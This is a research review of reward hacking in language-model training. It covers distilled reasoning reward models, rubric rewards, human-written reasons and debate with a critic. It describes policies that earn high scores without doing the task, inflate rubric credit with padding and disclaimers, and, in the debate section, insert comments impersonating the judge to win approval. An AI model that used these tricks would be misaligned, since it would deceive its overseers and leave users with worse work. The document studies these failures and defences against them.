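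Liu and colleagues also gave a score-only model some of the overseer's thinking in another form, a rubric that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each instruction. The 14-billion-parameter model read the rubric both while learning to score and while scoring the policy. It still gave one overall score, whereas other methods train the policy on scores for the separate criteria. Policies hacked this reward model too.

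### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

Before training any policy, the team measured how well each reward model agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Reward model | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only, 14B | 87.82 | Fell |
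| Score-only with rubrics, 14B | 89.72 | Fell |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 4B | 85.10 | Fell |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 8B | 85.99 | Fell |
| Reasoning, distilled, 4B | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, distilled, 8B | 89.34 | Kept rising |

Agreement with the overseer was 89.72 for the score-only model with rubrics, 89.34 for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 87.82 for the score-only model without rubrics. A developer choosing by agreement would have picked the model with rubrics, but only the reasoning model avoided reward hacking, as measured by gpt-oss-120b. For the 4-billion-parameter model, distillation raised agreement by less than one point and left it below that of both 14-billion-parameter models, yet it reversed the outcome of training.

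The amount of reasoning also mattered. The team set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high reasoning effort and distilled each version into an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 |

Hacking was worst in policies trained against the low-effort model. The medium-effort model gave better results, especially for the policy based on Qwen2.5, but on average it did not match the high-effort model. The low-effort model had fewer training examples, about 125,000, because the team dropped cases where less reasoning had led to a different score. The medium-effort model had as many examples as the high-effort one, so the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern.

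A smaller experiment with reward models that compare two responses gave the same result. The score-only version matched the overseer's choice in 90.0 per cent of pairs, and the reasoning version matched it in 94.8 per cent. The policy hacked the score-only version, but its win rate as judged by gpt-oss-120b stayed high with the reasoning version. Training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long as training on individual scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

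### What the high scores were for

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. They found that the policy had learned to produce outputs that consistently persuaded gpt-oss-120b to give a high score without doing what the user had asked. The scoring instructions already included warnings to mark down any output written to obtain a high score. The researchers strengthened these warnings several times, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect the pattern.

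The outputs also persuaded a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of difficult requests, uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. The policy, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored 39.1 per cent on the other prompts, which are mostly technical. The Llama policy trained against the pairwise reasoning model had also learned to persuade the judge. It scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the other prompts, close to the 92.4 and 86.8 per cent of OpenAI's o3. The policies based on Qwen models did less well on this benchmark.

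This is still reward hacking, but the gold score did not show it because the gold model also scored the policy's outputs too highly. Gao and colleagues' design has this known limitation, and here it hid the most important result.

Distilling the overseer's reasoning into the reward model may have relocated the problem, from errors that only the reward model made to errors that it shared with the overseer. (Relocation in the formal sense of Lamparth and colleagues would require measurements of other surface features, which this experiment doesn't provide.) The comparison between reward models supports this interpretation. With the same starting policies and instructions, optimization found outputs that satisfied only the reward model when it was trained without the reasoning, but outputs that also satisfied the overseer when the reasoning was included. Distillation would produce this result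 if it removed many of the reward model's own errors and left the shared ones as the easiest remaining source of reward.

The reasoning was also imperfect. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the explanations that gpt-oss-120b gave when it chose the right response on HelpSteer3, a set of expert human preferences. In 37.9 per cent of those cases, the explanation did not match the reference reasons. A reward model that learns to reproduce such reasoning will probably learn some of its flaws.

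The GPT-4.1 result is the main evidence against the idea that the reward model inherited the weakness. GPT-4.1 did not teach the reward model anything, yet the outputs worked on GPT-4.1 too. The weakness may be common among language models, and the Qwen3 models could have had it before they saw any of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The distilled reasoning may also have worked by prolonging the policy's search. A policy stops searching once it can easily earn a 9, but a stricter reward model keeps it searching until it finds something that works. The sudden acceleration after step 700 fits this explanation, and the slow rise before it may even have been real improvement.

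These objections concern where the shared weakness came from. They don't refute the looser claim that better imitation of the overseer moved optimization onto errors the overseer also makes. Testing the original Qwen3 models, and reward models distilled from a different overseer, on the same outputs would help settle whether the weakness was inherited.

### Why agreement on a test set predicts so little

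A test set measures how often a reward model is wrong on ordinary responses, but a policy can learn to exploit a single kind of error, even a rare one. Suppose a reward model matches the overseer perfectly except on one kind of bad output, which it scores 9. The starting policy produces this output once in 10,000 responses, and all its other responses score 5. A test on 738 responses has a 7 per cent chance of including any of these bad outputs. With a KL penalty of β = 0.4, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad output by e^10, or about 22,000, and produces it 69 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues' main runs had no KL penalty.

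Lai and colleagues found a similar gap between two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When the researchers trained the same policy against each model, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the policy's average score on tests of science, coding and general ability kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

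Reasoning can improve a reward model's test accuracy while making it worse to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing, using an overseer trained on Reddit users' votes for stories. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reward models that reasoned first predicted the overseer's verdicts better than those that only gave an answer. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the answer-only models trained policies that the overseer rated higher. The policies were rated on the Elo scale, which measures relative strength from pairwise comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained against the answer-only model peaked at 961, and the one trained against the reasoning model peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460.

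This does not contradict Liu and colleagues. The overseer in the creative-writing study wrote no reasoning, so the reasoning reward models were trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, the method that also failed with gpt-oss-120b. The answer-only models learned by ordinary imitation, so the two kinds of model differed in training method as well as format. The overseer's answer-only format may also have favoured answer-only reward models. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

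Several other studies report a loose link between benchmark scores and training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy on its benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, and that it is a better guide to best-of-N selection. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always produce a better policy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores partly by making responses longer, while the 72-billion-parameter model kept lengths much more stable. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm in training and a few help. Weighting the errors by their likely harm usually predicted results better, but the correlation could still be weak.

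Accuracy is more informative when reward models differ widely. It can rule out a bad reward model, but it doesn't reliably separate the good ones. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against LLM judges that saw no reference answer. The judges' initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across 12 combinations of judge and policy. Its rank correlation with how deeply the policy eventually fooled the judge was −0.69, so better judges tended to be fooled less. The weakest judges ended up accepting almost every wrong answer. Yet results varied widely among three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.89. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by between 37 and 85 per cent of the maximum possible increase.

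### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing, so rewarding correct verdicts also reinforces many bad explanations. Lai and colleagues measured how often correct verdicts came with bad explanations. They had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile reference reasons for each correct choice and then check whether a reward model's explanation identified them. Explanations failed this check for 37 to 62 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20 to 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's, depending on the benchmark.

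Across the reward models that the team trained policies against, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policies' performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter score, which required both the right verdict and matching reasons, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Those figures probably exaggerate the stricter score's advantage, because they rest on a handful of reward models with very similar accuracies, and the one that led to a collapse could account for much of the correlation. Gemini 3 Pro also checked explanations against reasons it had prepared itself, which may be why only 2 to 6 per cent of its own correct verdicts failed the check.

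The same team then trained reward models by rewarding them only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. Policies trained with a 14-billion-parameter reward model of this kind averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 when the reward model had been rewarded for the verdict alone. Most of the reference reasons came from Gemini, because detailed human explanations are scarce.

### Reasons written by people

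In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the explanations that human annotators had written for HelpSteer3. A language model split each explanation into separate points, such as a missing product name or a broken word limit. The reward model listed its own points before choosing, and another language model matched the two lists one to one. The reward was the quality of the match if the choice was correct and zero if it was wrong.

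Training on verdicts alone made the reward model's reasons worse. The share of its points that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent, and points about style alone became more common. The share of human points that it also made fell from 25 to 21 per cent. Adding the human reasons to the reward raised that share to 37 per cent and almost eliminated the one-sided praise. On creative writing, which a different group of annotators had labelled, that share rose only from 24 to 25 per cent.

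A policy trained against the improved reward model scored 69 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 62 per cent for verdict-only training. On the harder prompts the scores were 21 and 19 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. But on this benchmark GPT-4.1 gave high marks to outputs that hadn't done the task, so a higher score is weak evidence of better work.

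Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also rewarded agreement with HelpSteer3's human critiques, and trained a second model to estimate that agreement for pairs without a critique. They tested the reward model without relying on a judge's opinion by using it for best-of-N selection on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works. Without selection, the policy solved 77.1 per cent of the problems. Choosing the best of eight responses with a verdict-only reward model lowered this to 75.0 per cent, while using the reward model trained with critiques raised it to 86.0 per cent. On mathematics the difference was smaller, 67.6 against 66.0 per cent. In a short reinforcement-learning run, four LLM judges preferred the policy trained with the critique-based reward model in 52 per cent of comparisons, even though its responses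 were shorter, and the other policy in 39 per cent.

The evidence for human-written reasons is still thin, and much of it comes from one dataset. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also takes its critiques from HelpSteer3. It combines 12,000 pairs with critiques and 48,000 with only verdicts, and trains a helper model to list the points that a good critique of each pair should cover. The resulting reward models improved on all seven benchmarks, but such gains have been a poor guide to what a policy will learn. The paper also describes human critiques as scarce and costly, so the method is partly a way to get more use out of a small number of them.

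A person's explanation may also omit what decided the verdict. A rater persuaded by a confident tone might write that the answer was accurate, and a reward model trained on that explanation would learn the bias along with a plausible justification for it. Researchers could test whether human reasons have special value by training reward models on human-written and model-written reasons for the same pairs, then having experts with enough time judge the resulting policies.

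## Rubrics written in place of a single verdict

An overseer can write a rubric in advance instead of explaining a verdict afterwards. The rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. A language model, the checker, then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. Writing a rubric takes care and expertise, but only once per prompt, and checking answers against it takes little effort.

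Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, introduced this method for questions in medicine and science. Language models wrote the rubrics, usually with a reference answer to work from. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of the formula that keeps the reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / (weight of all criteria)

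Undesirable criteria have negative weights, which the formula counts without the minus sign.

One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. One answer might give the safe dose and the reason for it in two sentences, while another might work through the formula, mention the risk and then recommend all 780 mEq anyway.

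| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Brief, safe answer | Detailed, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the reduced dose | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Not met | Met |
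| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Reward | | 10/23 = 0.43 | 11/23 = 0.48 |

The dangerous answer wins even though the checker made no mistakes. If a careless checker also credited that answer for showing the calculation and didn't notice that the reduced dose was missing, the answer's reward would rise to 0.61.

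### Why naming the criteria might help

Gunjal and colleagues propose rubrics partly because ordinary reward models tend to overfit to length and formatting. A rubric lists what the overseer values, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score unless it is one of the criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. The policy trained on science questions gained up to 7 per cent on a multiple-choice test, where the correct answers don't depend on a judge.

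The objection is that each check is still a small verdict, which a response can pass on surface features. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase changed it by about 1. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

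A biased judge can also reward surface features that the rubric doesn't mention. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a rubric judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the judge's original score stalled or fell. The policy generally started doing this sooner when the feature had accompanied successful answers early in training. The experiment shows that a rubric doesn't protect against a biased judge, but it can't measure how common such biases are because the researchers planted them.

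### Credits that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated mistakes by the checker from faults in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written largely by language models. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak checker and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same responses against the same criteria but took no part in training. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak checker agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong checker agreed on 92 per cent in each field.

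Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the checker now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak checker, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise under the weak checker in medicine.

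A credit counts as rejected only if every judge rejects it, so the researchers call these figures lower bounds. But a criterion whose mark has just changed is more likely than average to be a borderline case or a chance error, so some credits would be rejected even without exploitation. The rise in the figures under the weak checker is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than their level. HealthBench scores, assigned by GPT-4.1, support this reading. Under the weak checker they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong checker they reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

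A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error, which the bicarbonate rubric can illustrate:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36 per cent): the checker accepts the calculation although the criterion also requires the reduced dose.
- Treating something implied as stated (35 per cent): the answer recommends a small dose, and the checker credits it with explaining why.
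- Imprecise matching (29 per cent): the criterion requires about 150 mEq over four hours, and the checker accepts advice to correct the acidity slowly.

The weak checker made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. So a better checker seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't need it. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how probable the same policy found those responses without the rubric:

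gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when shown the rubric. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak checker's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it gave no indication of when to stop.

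### What an accurate checker still rewards

Next, the researchers had the panel compare the trained policy's responses with the starting model's, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong checker, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent. The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7.

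| Quality, rated without the rubric | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges rated the trained policy higher on completeness but lower overall. A strong checker reduced the overall decline by roughly half in medicine and about four fifths in science.

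Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward answers for what they include and rarely penalize them for including what they should leave out. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and 8.6 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 28 to 43 per cent, with the largest gain on safety disclaimers, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52 to 50 per cent. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

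Some criteria are themselves close to surface features. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer the question, but a checker that applied the rubric accurately would require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice.

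The evidence linking presence-based criteria to lower quality is correlational. The researchers ran each setup once and did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria. Among responses to the same prompt over the course of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The longer answers may contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

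Judges without a rubric have biases too. Their instructions in this study were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it makes a long answer more likely to lose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much judges without rubrics can differ. Two such judges compared answers from a rubric-trained model with answers from the untrained model. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model's answers in 66 and 94 per cent of pairs. In science, one preferred them in 1 per cent of pairs and the other in 90 per cent. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model's answers.

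The same paper tested whether adding up the criteria causes some of the harm, as it did in the bicarbonate example. In medicine, training a 4-billion-parameter policy raised its score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual cases from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent did not change the second score. One variant of the training kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, so that a response earned points only if it met every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss. Rewriting each group as one requirement, with a clause describing what would void it, raised the score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's. Adding up the criteria therefore explains only part of the decline.

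### Dropping and repairing criteria

A trick that satisfies one criterion pays off at every training step if the rubric never changes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe such exploitation as overfitting to a single rubric. Yang and colleagues respond by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step:

reward = weight of kept criteria met / weight of all kept criteria

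GRPO compares the responses to a prompt with one another, so they are all scored on the same kept criteria. A response that is better on many criteria will usually win whichever ones are kept, while a response that relies on a trick to satisfy one criterion wins only when that criterion is kept. The researchers offer this as an intuition, since their experiments don't establish the mechanism.

GPT-4o-mini served as the checker while Qwen3 models were trained, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the gold judge, marked their responses to prompts from other datasets. When training used every criterion, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on medical prompts peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses rose to 72 per cent. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in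 medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science.

The gold score peaked at about the same level with and without dropout, so the benefit came from a slower decline afterwards. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without, so about three quarters of the decline remained. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did worse than dropping none, and so did giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between responses. Most settings had only one training run.

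Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 per cent of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50 per cent and improved the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric never contained. The gold judge also scored responses against rubrics, though different ones from those used in training, so it could have missed the kind of harm that appeared only when judges worked without a rubric.

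Other researchers change the rubric or how responses are checked against it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time, a language model extracts that value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A response that clearly fails an essential criterion gets a total reward of zero, as the dangerous bicarbonate answer would under this rule.

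Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, attack each rubric before training. A language model studies the rubric and tries to earn a high score with an answer that helps the user as little as it can. For comparison, the model also answers the question honestly, with the rubric hidden from it. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the other by at least 0.20, the system counts the rubric as hackable and revises it, adding criteria that favour the honest answer.

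Nearly 99 per cent of the model-written rubrics were hackable by this strict standard, which also counts cases where the honest answer wins narrowly. A third of the 12,147 successful attacks contained wrong content that no criterion penalized, and another third relied on loose wording. The attacks were also added to a system that already revised its tasks and rubrics during training. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 2.7 points on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark also scored with rubrics.

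### Weights learned from preferences

Someone also has to decide how much weight each criterion gets. *From Constitutions to Control* turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three language models each ranked responses according to the constitution and scored them on the criteria, and the researchers fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution opposes it, but Qwen's was near zero and gpt-oss-20b's was negative, so the problem depends on which model does the ranking. A positive weight may also reflect some quality the criteria miss, such as warmth.

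This weight was visible, unlike a preference hidden inside a neural reward model, and the researchers could replace it with a penalty. They then fine-tuned each model on the responses that scored highest under the new weights. After this training, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

A second experiment gives the best evidence that named criteria can block a bias in the labels. The researchers altered preference labels for job recommendations to increasingly favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while policies trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric had a criterion for whether a response treated people differently because of their gender, but none that could express which jobs should go to women or men. In both experiments,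 however, the researchers only fine-tuned policies on the best responses from a fixed set. Reinforcement learning would give a policy far more opportunity to find gaps in the criteria.

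## Verdicts reached by debate

A rubric can only cover the mistakes its writer expected, but a critic that reads the actual response can look for any mistake, and debate gives it a reason to look hard. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. An opponent can attack a fluent but wrong answer by pointing out a single serious error.

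Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks a single argument can settle questions whose answers have short proofs, a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions like who wins certain board games. A proof that one player wins has to include a reply to every possible defence. In a debate, the opponent picks the best defence, so the judge has to follow only one line of play. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Having agents compete to convince it raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

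*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that debate assumes telling the truth is easier than lying, and leaves open whether this holds for claims that nobody can easily check. Early tests with language models often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters argued about a story the judge had not read, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in it. Debate helped in that setting. Results were more mixed in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which included tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

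*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debaters with "consultants", which argue for an answer without an opponent. As the debaters improved, they used more evidence from the text. The consultants became more repetitive and learned arguments that convinced the judge they had trained with but not other models.

### Live and distilled debate

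Developers can use debate to train a policy in two ways. In live debate, a critic answers every response the policy writes during training, and the judge reads both before giving the reward. In distilled debate, the judge evaluates debates about a sample of responses, and a reward model learns to predict the outcomes. Training then uses only the reward model, which receives the response but not the critique that decided the verdict.

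Live debate also exists outside language models. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) defines the reward for a decision as the value of a game in which one player presents evidence for that decision and another presents evidence for a baseline decision. A model of a human judge scores each decision given that evidence, so the evidence is available whenever the system computes a reward.

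Distilled debate is attractive because it takes fewer model calls than debating every answer. *VeRA* (2026) reports a test of debate on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. The share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 55.1 per cent with a single GPT-5.2 judge to 92.5 per cent with debate, and the number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 24.7 to 3.0. But debate took up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, and some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. At 25 calls each, the 15,000 rewards in the legal-reasoning run could take 375,000 calls, compared with 15,000 for a reward model trained on debate outcomes.

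### When a critique improves the verdict

Both uses depend on debate giving better verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had strong models solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles, while weaker models judged whether each solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the solver argued for its own solution. In the debates, a critic based on the same strong model also took part and was free to agree with the solution.

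The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights correct and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution instead of summarizing the debate.

| Strong model and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
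|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points. The judges in these pairings accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer the more important error for training, because it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward.

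In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique to read. Because these happened together, it isn't possible to tell from five pairings which one matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by the same researchers that adds a mathematics task, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the verdicts, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

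A critic may help less when no fact can settle the dispute. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had LLM judges compare pairs of responses to general requests, then lengthened one response in each pair and asked again. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept its verdict in 73.6 per cent of cases when it worked alone, but in only 65.4 per cent after one exchange with a critic based on the same model. The drop appeared with every combination of judge and critic, and further rounds didn't reverse it.

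Labels from such debates could therefore contain more length bias than labels from a single judge. But the verdicts also became less stable when the researchers swapped the order of the responses or told the judge which one most people preferred. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree, which may have made the verdicts more erratic overall. Repeating the debates without lengthening anything would show how much of the change was due to chance. This matters for distilled debate because a reward model would learn a length bias but could not learn random variation in the verdicts.

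### Training with a critic in the loop

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested live debate at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, using a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress and did not show them to the judge or the policy.

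Each debate had four steps:

1. The policy reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the solution and writes a critique, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward is the share r of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r, apart from penalties for breaking the format or the word limit.

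Training as solver and as critic updates the same weights. The baseline has no critic, and another run rewards the solver for matching the true answer.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. An MCC of 1 means the verdicts are always right, and 0 means they are unrelated to the truth. If 73 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts almost everything is right about 73 per cent of the time, but its MCC is close to zero.

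Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 per cent before declining. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and remained near that level for many more steps. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap in peak accuracy.

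Two points of peak accuracy is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues regard the stability as more useful. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop.

In the baseline, the solver learned to fool the judge by writing comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments, and by 60 per cent of the way, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

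In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first, which gives 128 orders. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may arrive later in the afternoon or may already have been typed. Most of the remaining text is imagined approval, including a remark that the critic can't find flaws, and the judge accepted the solution.

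In a run with a critic, the solver minimized an expression by using a value at which the problem's conditions could not hold. The critic explained briefly that the relevant equation has only one real root at that value, but the problem requires three positive roots. The judge rejected the solution.

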